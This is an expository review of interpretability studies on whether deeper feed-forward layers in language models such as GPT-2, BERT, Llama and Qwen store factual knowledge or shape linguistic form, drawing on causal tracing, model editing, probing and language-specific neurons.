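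Yang and colleagues report that recall takes place deeper in Qwen3-8B than in GPT-J, but their figures for GPT-J are unreliable. They place its query layers at 16 to 18 in one passage and at 3 to 8 in another. They place its value layers at 28 to 30 and at 26 to 28, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. For facts about languages and about sports teams, their rankings of feed-forward layers are also identical to those for attention layers, which may be a copying error. The query layers do seem to be deeper in Qwen3-8B, but the value layers are not deeper as a share of each model's depth.

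Their editing method, ACE, changes both sets of layers and is meant for questions that combine several facts, such as which country a player's sport comes from. Qwen3-8B answered 58.2% of these questions correctly after editing with ACE, compared with 30.2% after editing with ROME, even when ROME changed the same number of layers. ACE evidently works better for such questions, but given Hase and colleagues' findings, its success is weak evidence of where the original facts were stored.

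A layer's role can also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 training snapshots of the 32-layer OLMo-7B with the finished model. Using 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*, they traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each predicted token. They classed a component as general if it contributed throughout the sentence and as specialised if it contributed mainly to names or answers.

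The model learned facts about places earlier than facts about people. It first answered 80% of questions about places correctly after about 104 billion tokens of training, and reached the same level for people after about 293 billion. Across the training snapshots and the finished model, the number of attention heads in use rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and many changed roles. Most feed-forward layers remained general. Some specialised in answers for a time, then usually became general again.

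This suggests that no feed-forward layer in OLMo-7B is reserved for facts. However, Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit, and a layer with thousands of neurons will look general even if many of them are specialised. They also set a much higher threshold for feed-forward layers than for attention heads, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two. The study therefore cannot show which layers contain the neurons for facts.

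### Stock phrases and facts

A small replication of causal tracing suggests that GPT-2 XL completes fixed phrases in earlier layers than it recalls facts, which is evidence against the view that deeper layers always handle wording. The replication used about 40 prompts of three kinds: strings such as ".co.uk" and the digits of pi, English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and facts such as "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff".

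In each prompt, the experimenter added noise to one token, then restored one state at a time, either at that token or at the end of the prompt. Restoring a state at the noised token brought back the right continuation in the lower layers, but in higher layers this only worked at the end of the prompt. The layers where this changed are roughly where the information moved from the token to the end of the prompt.

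The relevant information moved around layers 7 to 13 of 48 for the strings, layers 15 to 22 for the English phrases, and layers 25 to 35 for facts. Completing a memorised phrase counts as form, yet the information moved much earlier for the phrases than for facts.

The comparison has obvious weaknesses. The fact prompts usually had more words between the noised token and the end of the prompt, and the model was less confident about them. A few checks suggested that distance mattered little, but the sample was too small to be sure. The experiment also restored the whole residual stream, so it cannot separate the effect of feed-forward layers from that of attention. The result still counts against the simple rule that models process facts first and wording last. But choosing a verb ending or a register may differ from recalling a memorised phrase, and could happen later.

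### The depths compared

The table below shows each layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. These values are approximate, partly because some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1. OLMo-7B is missing because the study of that model gives no depth for facts.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different positions in the text. In GPT-2 XL, feed-forward layers have their largest traced effect at the end of the subject, about a third of the way through the network. Methods that measure neurons at the answer place facts near the output in BERT, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. The two kinds of method may be detecting different stages of the same process, but none of these studies applied both to the same facts in the same model.

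| Model (layers) | Method | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (12) | Attribution at the answer, Dai and colleagues | Mostly the topmost | Near the output |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Tracing feed-forward layers at the subject, Meng and colleagues | Centred on 17 | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Edits that generalise best, Meng and colleagues | 18 | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Facts in the weights of attention heads, Geva and colleagues | Mostly 24–45 | 50–94% |
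| GPT-J (28) | Tracing facts one at a time, Hase and colleagues | Widely spread, including 1–3 and 16–20 | 4–71% |
| GPT-J (28) | Value neurons at the answer, Yang and colleagues | 26–28, with conflicting figures | 93–100% |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | Value neurons at the answer, Yang and colleagues | 28–32 | 78–89% |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Tracing when stock phrases and strings reach the last token | 7–22 | 15–46% |
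| GPT-2 XL (48) | Tracing when facts reach the last token | 25–35 | 52–73% |

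## Is grammar stored in the same way as facts?

The method that located knowledge neurons in BERT also finds neurons for grammar in the same upper layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, conclude that feed-forward layers do not store knowledge, only patterns in how the model chooses tokens. Their experiments give good reason to doubt that BERT's upper layers specialise in facts, but are weaker evidence that feed-forward layers hold no knowledge.

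### Two neurons for singular and plural

BLiMP is a test set of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". Niu and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs with 12-layer BERT. They blanked out "this", "that", "these" or "those" and looked for the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, using the attribution scores Dai and colleagues had used for facts. To avoid selecting neurons tied to one sentence, they put each combination of determiner and noun, such as "those horses", into all 1,000 sentences.

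Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from 0) scored highly for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 did the reverse less consistently, scoring highly for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". A neuron in layer 11 scored highly for at least 90% of the combinations with each singular word, but the researchers excluded it because it also scored highly for 3% of the combinations with "these". The claim that two neurons handle grammatical number therefore depends partly on which neurons the researchers chose to keep.

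Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "several" and "every". It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" usually precedes a plural noun, so Niu and colleagues argue that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule. The neuron might also represent the idea of more than one thing, which would explain both effects. Number is partly about meaning, so even this neuron is hard to classify as purely form.

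The edits changed probabilities a great deal but seldom changed the answer. The probability of "this" roughly quadrupled and that of "those" fell to about two fifths of its original value, yet the model's accuracy dropped only from 100% to 94.8%. In three variants of the test, with irregular nouns or an added adjective, accuracy dropped by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. As a hypothetical example, if "those" started at 10% and "that" at 0.1%, cutting the first to 4% and tripling the second to 0.3% would still leave "those" far ahead. The two neurons contribute to agreement, but the rest of the model supplies most of the preference for the correct word.

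Edits to knowledge neurons are similarly weak. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which such edits produced the intended new fact in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### The same layers, at least in BERT

In BERT, the neurons for grammatical agreement and those for facts are both mostly in the topmost layers. Niu and colleagues also measured how consistently the same neurons mattered across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT scored between 0.55 and 0.67 for agreement and between 0.21 and 0.87 for different types of fact. The researchers suggest that a single mechanism may handle both agreement and facts.

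Their results for GPT-2 fit this less well. In the 12-layer version, agreement scored between 0.15 and 0.24, lower than all 34 types of fact. For agreement between a determiner and the noun after it, 21 of the 30 neurons they list are in layer 0, the first layer. In the 32-layer LLaMA-2 7B, most of the agreement neurons are again near the output.

The BERT result could also come from the method, since attribution scores measured at the blank may be higher for neurons near the output regardless of which kind of word is missing. This weakens the knowledge view, because Dai and colleagues' main evidence that BERT stores facts in its upper layers applies equally to grammatical agreement, as in "those horses".

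Niu and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Meng and colleagues had found the largest feed-forward effect for facts around layer 17. For subject-verb agreement, as in "The key to the cabinets is", the largest effect was in layers 30 to 35. This favours the view that deeper feed-forward layers handle form, although facts also showed a weaker effect in later layers.

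A second trace is harder to interpret. The probability of "documentaries" after "Rebecca was criticizing these good" stayed between about 0.005% and 0.006%. "These" indicates that a plural noun is coming, but not which one. Comparing the probabilities of "documentaries" and "documentary" would have tested agreement better.

### Symmetry and synonyms

After a successful edit to a fact, a language model should give the new fact however the prompt is worded. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one feed-forward layer.

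Their symmetry test reverses the edited statement. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" instead of "Ottawa". The edit worked, but the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". To pass, it had to give "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy".

The synonym test replaces a word with an equivalent. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". In a larger test, Niu and colleagues changed people's fields of work and then asked for their occupations. If an edit moved Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should assign a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher".

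| Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer to the edited prompt | 96.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Synonym, from field to occupation | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Symmetry, after editing "The capital of Canada is" and similar prompts | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Symmetry, after editing "Ottawa is the capital of" and similar prompts | 23.7% | 33.4% |

Many of these edits failed to change the model's knowledge. They changed its answer to one sentence but not to a paraphrase of that sentence, so they altered only its wording.

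An edit to grammar was just as narrow. Niu and colleagues edited the model to write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The model then also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used a plural verb after "The pilots". The edit had changed the verb used with "the authors" without changing the rule for plural subjects.

Niu et al. (2024) conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", associations that make certain tokens more likely in certain contexts. Some of these patterns resemble a grammatical category or a fact, but they argue that none amounts to knowledge of grammar or facts.

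### Crude edits or missing knowledge?

The edit failed under paraphrase, so it was narrow, but the original knowledge may have been broader. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", so its original association survived rewording.

The formula for ROME helps explain the difference. The edit links the new output to k, the neuron activations at the end of the subject. If a paraphrase produces different activations k′, the share of the change that carries over at the edited layer is

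(C⁻¹k)·k′ / (C⁻¹k)·k

Leaving out C, suppose "toothache" gives three neurons activations of (2, 1, 0) and "tooth pain" gives them (1, 0, 2). Then k·k is 5 and k·k′ is 2, so only 40% of the change carries over to "tooth pain". That may be too little for "lawyer" to overtake "dentist". ROME did much better on Meng and colleagues' reworded prompts, probably because those prompts kept the subject's name and so produced similar activations.

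The symmetry test also requires more than consistency. Someone told that Canada had moved its capital to Rome might still complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", since nobody said that Italy had lost its capital. The grammar example has a similar problem. Meng and colleagues counted it as a success when an edit left similar subjects unchanged, so by their standard "the pilots" should have kept its plural verb.

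The results count against a simple version of the knowledge view, in which each fact has one entry in one layer and the model uses that entry however the prompt is worded. If that were true, changing the entry would have changed the answer for every wording. But a fact could be spread over several layers, or one layer could have separate keys for "toothache" and "tooth pain" that both lead to "dentist". Whether the second arrangement counts as knowledge or as a set of token patterns depends partly on how those terms are defined.

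Later studies support some of the criticism but keep the idea of stored facts. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) agrees that assigning each fact to a few fixed neurons is too rigid and neglects attention. It proposes linking neurons to the query instead, and reports that an editing method based on this idea works better. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on LessWrong, finds that ROME edits have many limitations and warns against inferring too much from them.

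Better editing methods also update more of the facts that follow from an edit. Niu and colleagues cite an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin, but the editing methods of the time passed only about half of such tests. ACE, which edits two sets of layers, later did much better than ROME on questions that combine several facts, though it still got many of them wrong. At least part of the earlier failure was therefore due to the editing method.

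### Do grammar and facts use the same connections?

Grammar and facts could depend on different parts of the same layers. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

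Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The other five required reasoning, tracking a situation or recalling a fact, such as the capital of France. In one form task, which used invented words, the model should continue "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" with "trults". It cannot have memorised that plural, whereas it has to learn each country's capital separately.

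The circuits for a form task and another kind of task typically shared 11% of their combined connections. The circuits for two form tasks shared only slightly more, 15%. Both figures are low, but they are higher than the roughly 1% that two random circuits would share if each contained 2% of a model's connections. Differences in size limit how much two circuits can overlap. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had 0.71% of the connections and the largest circuit had 3.00%, so those two could share 24% at most.

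The circuits for form shared few connections, but they performed one another's tasks better than they performed the other five tasks. Hanna and colleagues take this as a sign that grammatical tasks may share some mechanisms. The result counts against Niu and colleagues' suggestion that grammar and facts share one mechanism, but it does not show that grammar has a single store. Each feed-forward layer is one unit in these circuits, so two tasks could use the same layer but different neurons within it.

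### Grammar neurons in Llama-3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) searched for neurons in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B that help predict the next word's part of speech. They used unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, and kept only those where the original text and ten continuations by another model agreed on whether the next word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

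In each layer, the researchers took the neurons that most often contributed strongly to each of four parts of speech, then removed those that contributed about equally to all four. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Because they started with a similar number of neurons from every layer, they were almost certain to find grammar neurons in all 32.

The share of neurons that passed the second step shows the effect of depth more clearly. It was 51% in layer 9, 94% in layer 24 and 48% in layer 32. A classifier that saw only which of these neurons contributed strongly was also more accurate in deeper layers, averaging 73% for the first five layers and 92% for the last five. Always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. The deeper layers appear to be more specific about the kind of word that comes next, although fewer neurons are selective in the final layer.

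Saki Norouzi and colleagues then switched off all 5,228 neurons and counted how often the predicted word changed its part of speech:

| Original prediction | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly matter, but most random neurons contribute little to any prediction. A fairer comparison would switch off neurons that contribute just as strongly but have no preference for a part of speech. The researchers also did not test whether the model could still recall facts. A neuron that promotes city names could count as a noun neuron, so some of the 5,228 may help recall facts.

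### Inflection is readable at every layer

If layers at particular depths handled linguistic form, a word's inflection should be easier to predict there. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested this with probes on 25 models and six languages. The probes used the residual stream after each layer to predict either a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, or its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked".

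Linear probes identified a word's inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer, except in Turkish, where accuracy was 85% to 92%. Their accuracy for the dictionary form started between 80% and 100% but usually fell with depth, to about 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large and 25% in Turkish models. So a word's grammatical form remains easy to recover in deeper layers, while the word itself becomes harder to identify.

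Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a random but fixed label for each word. The inflection probes did much better than these random-label probes, which suggests that they had found a general pattern. The probes for dictionary forms did barely better, so they may have memorised individual words. The paper is also inconsistent about whether more flexible probes recover the dictionary form better than linear ones, so it is unclear whether the information disappears in deeper layers or only becomes harder for a linear probe to find.

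These results count against the idea that information about form is available only at certain depths, but they do not show which layers produce it. The probes read the whole residual stream, not just the output of the feed-forward layers. They also read the form of a word already in the text, whereas a model about to write "goest" has to choose the ending of a word that is not there yet. The deeper feed-forward layers could still specialise in choosing such endings.

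### Which words feed-forward layers combine

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of feed-forward layers from that of attention. It estimates how much each earlier or later token contributes to a token's vector before and after the feed-forward layer. At "York" in "New York", for example, attention may already have brought in information from "New", and the feed-forward layer can make that part of the vector larger or smaller.

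In BERT and GPT-2, both with 12 layers, many of the 50 pairs of tokens that each layer strengthened most were parts of the same word, or words in a name or fixed expression. The feed-forward layer in GPT-2's third layer strengthened the link between "rather" and "than". The one in BERT's last layer strengthened the link between "Tokyo" and the blank in "Tokyo is the capital of ___". The first example concerns form and the second a fact, so the same kind of operation could handle both. However, one person labelled all the pairs, and these examples cannot establish how common each kind is.

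How much BERT's feed-forward layers strengthened a pair of tokens had little to do with how strongly the two tended to occur together (the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.14). This seems to conflict with Niu and colleagues' claim that their number neurons follow word frequency. But Kobayashi and colleagues counted two tokens as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same article, sentence or 512-token passage, which is a loose measure for expressions that depend on adjacent words. They also studied how whole layers combine their inputs, while Niu and colleagues studied which words two neurons make more likely.

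The feed-forward layers that changed the mixture most were the 3rd and the 9th to 11th in BERT, and mainly early ones in GPT-2. Much of this change then disappeared. In most layers, the residual stream was more than twice as large as the feed-forward output added to it, and the rescaling step that followed shrank the numbers in which that output was largest. A feed-forward layer's output alone can therefore exaggerate its effect on the model. This cancelling was weaker in BERT's 10th and 11th layers, the same depth at which Niu and colleagues found their two number neurons.

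## What do the deeper layers add to the prediction?

The deeper feed-forward layers raise the scores of some groups of related words and lower the scores of others. The last few layers mostly adjust a prediction that is nearly complete. Some of the word groups share a meaning and others share a grammatical role, so the groups alone do not show whether the layers handle form or knowledge. Multilingual models allow a cleaner comparison of form and knowledge because the same content can appear in several languages.

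### The words that neurons promote

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the logit lens to read the values of ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and of the 16-layer Wikipedia model whose trigger examples students had labelled in the 2020 study. Graduate students read the 30 tokens that each value raises most and looked for anything that at least four of the tokens had in common. They labelled each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For the Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary is full of names, they added a third label for names.

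| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 39.4% | 46% |
| Output of a whole layer, ignoring common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Most of the patterns in the neurons' values were semantic. The share of tokens that fit a pattern ranged from 40% to 70% across the layers of the Wikipedia model, and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. Values in early layers also promote recognisable groups of words, so this does not distinguish the deeper layers from them. The students found patterns in random vectors too, but in the Wikipedia model these were all names. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real values and 4% for random vectors.

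One value vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "burgers", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom". The words in the first group share a topic and those in the second share a grammatical role, but neither group is a fact. The first vector could help complete a sentence about what the English drink at four o'clock, but the association between the English and tea would have to come from the neuron's key or from other neurons.

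A layer's total output differs quite a bit from the individual values that make it up. In GPT-2, 34.2% of the output's top tokens belonged to patterns of common words and punctuation. Someone who reads only single neurons may therefore conclude that a layer promotes subjects such as food, and miss how much their sum promotes words like "the".

Even so, the readings of single values help predict what the model does. Geva and colleagues switched on ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" while GPT-2 continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

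The same study tested whether feed-forward layers work mainly by raising good candidates or by lowering bad ones. In the 24-layer GPT-2, when a layer moved the eventual answer to the top of the ranking, the ten neurons that contributed most raised that token's score by an average of 1.3 each. When a layer displaced the leading token, these neurons changed its score by only 0.1 on average, so it apparently lost its place because other tokens rose. In the last two layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

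### Prediction, suppression and confidence

Later work found many neurons that lower scores near the output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. In one copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the others, meaning neurons that activate on the same text. Almost all such neurons in the later layers have a clear effect on a particular set of tokens:

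| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a small set of related tokens | Years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers a small set of related tokens | Tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Tokens that begin with a space, against those that do not |

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but near the very end, suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five copies, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

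Unexpectedly, a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years activates more often when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many imperfect neurons to get a better estimate. This fits Gerstner and Schütze's finding that later neurons tend to remove what they detect.

Several of these examples concern form. A space at the start of a token usually marks a new word, so the partition neuron helps determine whether the model begins a new word or continues the current one. The year neuron is harder to classify. After "Abraham Lincoln was born in", it could help narrow the prediction to years, but it promotes every year in its range, so it cannot pick out the correct one, 1809.

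However, the same study found neurons that respond to grammar (plurals, negation and verb forms) throughout the network, not only in the deeper layers.

A few late neurons adjust only the model's confidence. Neuron 945 in layer 23 (the last layer, counting from 0) has unusually large weights, yet its value barely changes any token's score directly, because the output matrix maps it to nearly zero. The neuron still adds a large component to the residual stream. A rescaling step before the output matrix divides the stream by a measure of its size, so the added component shrinks everything else.

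Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 3 and 1. The softmax function gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the neuron makes the rescaling twice as strong, the scores fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the tokens. This neuron doesn't handle form or knowledge, and neither does one they found in layer 22, which writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident.

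### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place these neurons in a broader account of how a prediction develops. They studied GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
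| Feature engineering | Work out meaning from context | Probes for meaning improve, but the next token remains uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and uncertainty falls |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons appear, and feed-forward outputs grow |

The change from the second stage to the third occurs around the middle layers. One set of probes, used to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, performed best in these layers and worse after them. At about the same depth, the entropy of the logit lens predictions begins to fall steadily, as probability concentrates on fewer candidates.

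Across 16 models, prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit-lens prediction approached the model's final answer fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming more common. In the last tenth of the network, prediction neurons became rarer, while suppression neurons became more common and the feed-forward outputs grew larger.

The researchers also trained probes to predict, from 32 prediction and suppression neurons, whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own prediction. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than the model. This supports the idea that late neurons work as a group, at least for one feature of linguistic form. The experiment had no comparable test of factual knowledge, so it does not show that these neurons predict word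 endings better than facts.

To study the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating an earlier block did. Repeating layers at about 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. These layers apparently make a prediction more definite each time the model applies them.

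The researchers caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Falling entropy is also weak evidence of what kind of choice the model is making. Narrowing a list of cities to "Paris" would produce the same curve as narrowing "go", "goes" and "goest" to "goest".

### Do facts fade before the output?

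Probes for facts weaken in some later layers, but this depends heavily on which word comes next. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, tested Llama models on chemical elements. They wrote 11 templates for incomplete sentences, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and 11 for questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Mg?" They then trained a linear regression to predict the element's properties from the residual stream at the last token of each prompt.

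When the models were given sentences to continue, the probes did well in the middle layers and again in the last. When the models were given questions, the probe for an element's group (its column in the periodic table) became much less accurate in the later layers. The gap between the two kinds of prompt widened with depth and was larger in smaller models. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers mainly handle facts and the later layers mainly handle language patterns.

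A simpler explanation is that the model keeps the information it needs to predict the next token. After "The group of Mg is", the next token is the group number. After a question, it is usually a word such as "The", so the model doesn't need the number yet. Another of their tests supports this explanation. When a prompt asked for an element's atomic number, a probe could recover the element's group from the middle layers nearly as well as when the prompt asked for the group. In the later layers, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply, even though the atomic number the model was about to write is as much a fact as the group.

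These probes read the whole residual stream, so they cannot show what the feed-forward layers contributed. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed feed-forward outputs separately in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. He gave the model short texts like "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict 20 properties that people had listed for 300 objects, such as being edible.

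Accuracy on the feed-forward outputs peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell through the deeper layers and rose again at the end. That last rise would be surprising if deeper feed-forward layers turned steadily from meaning to form. Bogdan suggests the model becomes less abstract again as it prepares the next word. The outputs of the last layers may carry information about apples simply because the words likely to follow "apple" differ from those likely to follow "hammer".

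The depth of the peak also varied with the task. Information about whether two items were related, such as a church and an organ, was clearest in layers 8 to 12, and information about whether a four-item analogy was valid was clearest in layers 10 to 15. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and probed the final word, the information was clearest in deeper layers. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, information about relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. All these peaks are in the first half of the larger model or near the middle of the smaller one, but the larger model does not fit a single rise and fall from form to meaning and back.

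### The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small

The most detailed account of a single late layer comes from Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*. He studied the last feed-forward layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 neurons, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. On about 11% of the tokens, one neuron that signals uncertainty is strongly active, and 20 neurons, including that one, form three groups:

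| Group | Apparent role | Share of the layer's output on these tokens | Change in perplexity when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 core neurons | Raise "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 "differentiators" | Lower wrong candidates and repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 "specialists" | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The core neurons produce more than half of the output and make function words more likely, as the form view predicts. But the model works almost as well without them. Balogh argues that their contribution is mostly redundant because the residual stream already favours common words.

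The layer as a whole helps mainly when the text is unusual. Balogh used seven other neurons, most of which are active on ordinary text, to measure how predictable the context is. When none was active, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points. When all seven were active, it lowered that probability by 2.0 points, although it still moved the correct token into first place more often than out of it.

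To test whether the layer retrieves facts, Balogh used 160 prompts from 15 categories, each with the answer missing. He left out the neurons with identified roles and added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 others, starting with the largest. The answer reached the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts. The successes were mostly completions with few alternatives, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt ending in "France is".

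The median rank was 1,905, which is poor for retrieval but much better than chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The layer therefore seems to favour the answer somewhat, perhaps by amplifying what attention and earlier layers have already found. The test is also demanding because it omits the residual stream, to which these neurons normally add. A neuron that separates Paris from London could be useful even if it ranks both below hundreds of other tokens.

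He also repeated the search for knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues had carried out in BERT. For each of 20 prompts, he chose the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 neurons he had assigned roles to, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. The same few neurons appeared for nearly every fact, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Switching off each prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average, whereas in BERT the probability had fallen.

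This is strong evidence against fact storage in those neurons, but it comes from one layer of one small model. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers. He predicts that larger models will have the structure only in their last layer, and he accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle help recall facts. We can therefore infer little from this result about the other layers in the second half of a large model.

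### The same content in several languages

A sentence and its translation have nearly the same content, so neurons that respond to only one of them probably handle form. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) applied this idea to XGLM-1.7B, a 24-layer model trained on 30 languages. They fed it matching Czech and English sentences one token at a time and recorded the ten most active neurons in each feed-forward layer. They also tested how well individual neurons distinguished the two languages.

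Neurons near the input and the output did this best. In layers 8 to 15, fewer neurons responded only to Czech, but the number that responded only to English did not drop. The model was trained on about 93 times as much English as Czech, so its middle layers may process Czech largely with neurons that developed for English. The study covers one model and one pair of languages.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, extended the search to seven languages. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

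H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the scaled rate for language k. A neuron with scaled rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in three languages has an entropy of 0.64, while one equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided each was often active in at least one language.

In the 80-layer LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer had about 7,000 language-specific neurons, and layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. The number then rose to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. Translations of the same text had the most similar internal vectors in the middle layers, where these neurons were rarest. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers bring the languages into a shared space and the last layers turn the result into words in the right language.

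They then switched off each language's neurons and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.76 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 1.84 |

In one example, removing a model's Chinese neurons damaged the form of its answer but preserved the content. Asked in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest, the model mixed traditional characters with English but still described a climber who was excited to be there. In another test, setting the Indonesian neurons to their usual activations in Indonesian raised the share of answers correctly written in Indonesian from 40% to 99%, with little change in quality. These experiments changed neurons in all layers,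 so they cannot show how much the deeper layers contributed.

Later studies agree that many language-specific neurons are in the deeper layers, but disagree about how many are in the early layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found most of them in layers 17 to 28 and few in layers 0 to 15. Arora and colleagues found them throughout the model, but found no single neuron that controlled the output language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found them concentrated in the upper layers, with a second peak near the input in Llama-2-7B. It also found neurons specific to a culture rather than a language, distributed similarly across the layers. If those neurons respond to the subject of a text, the upper layers handle more than linguistic form.

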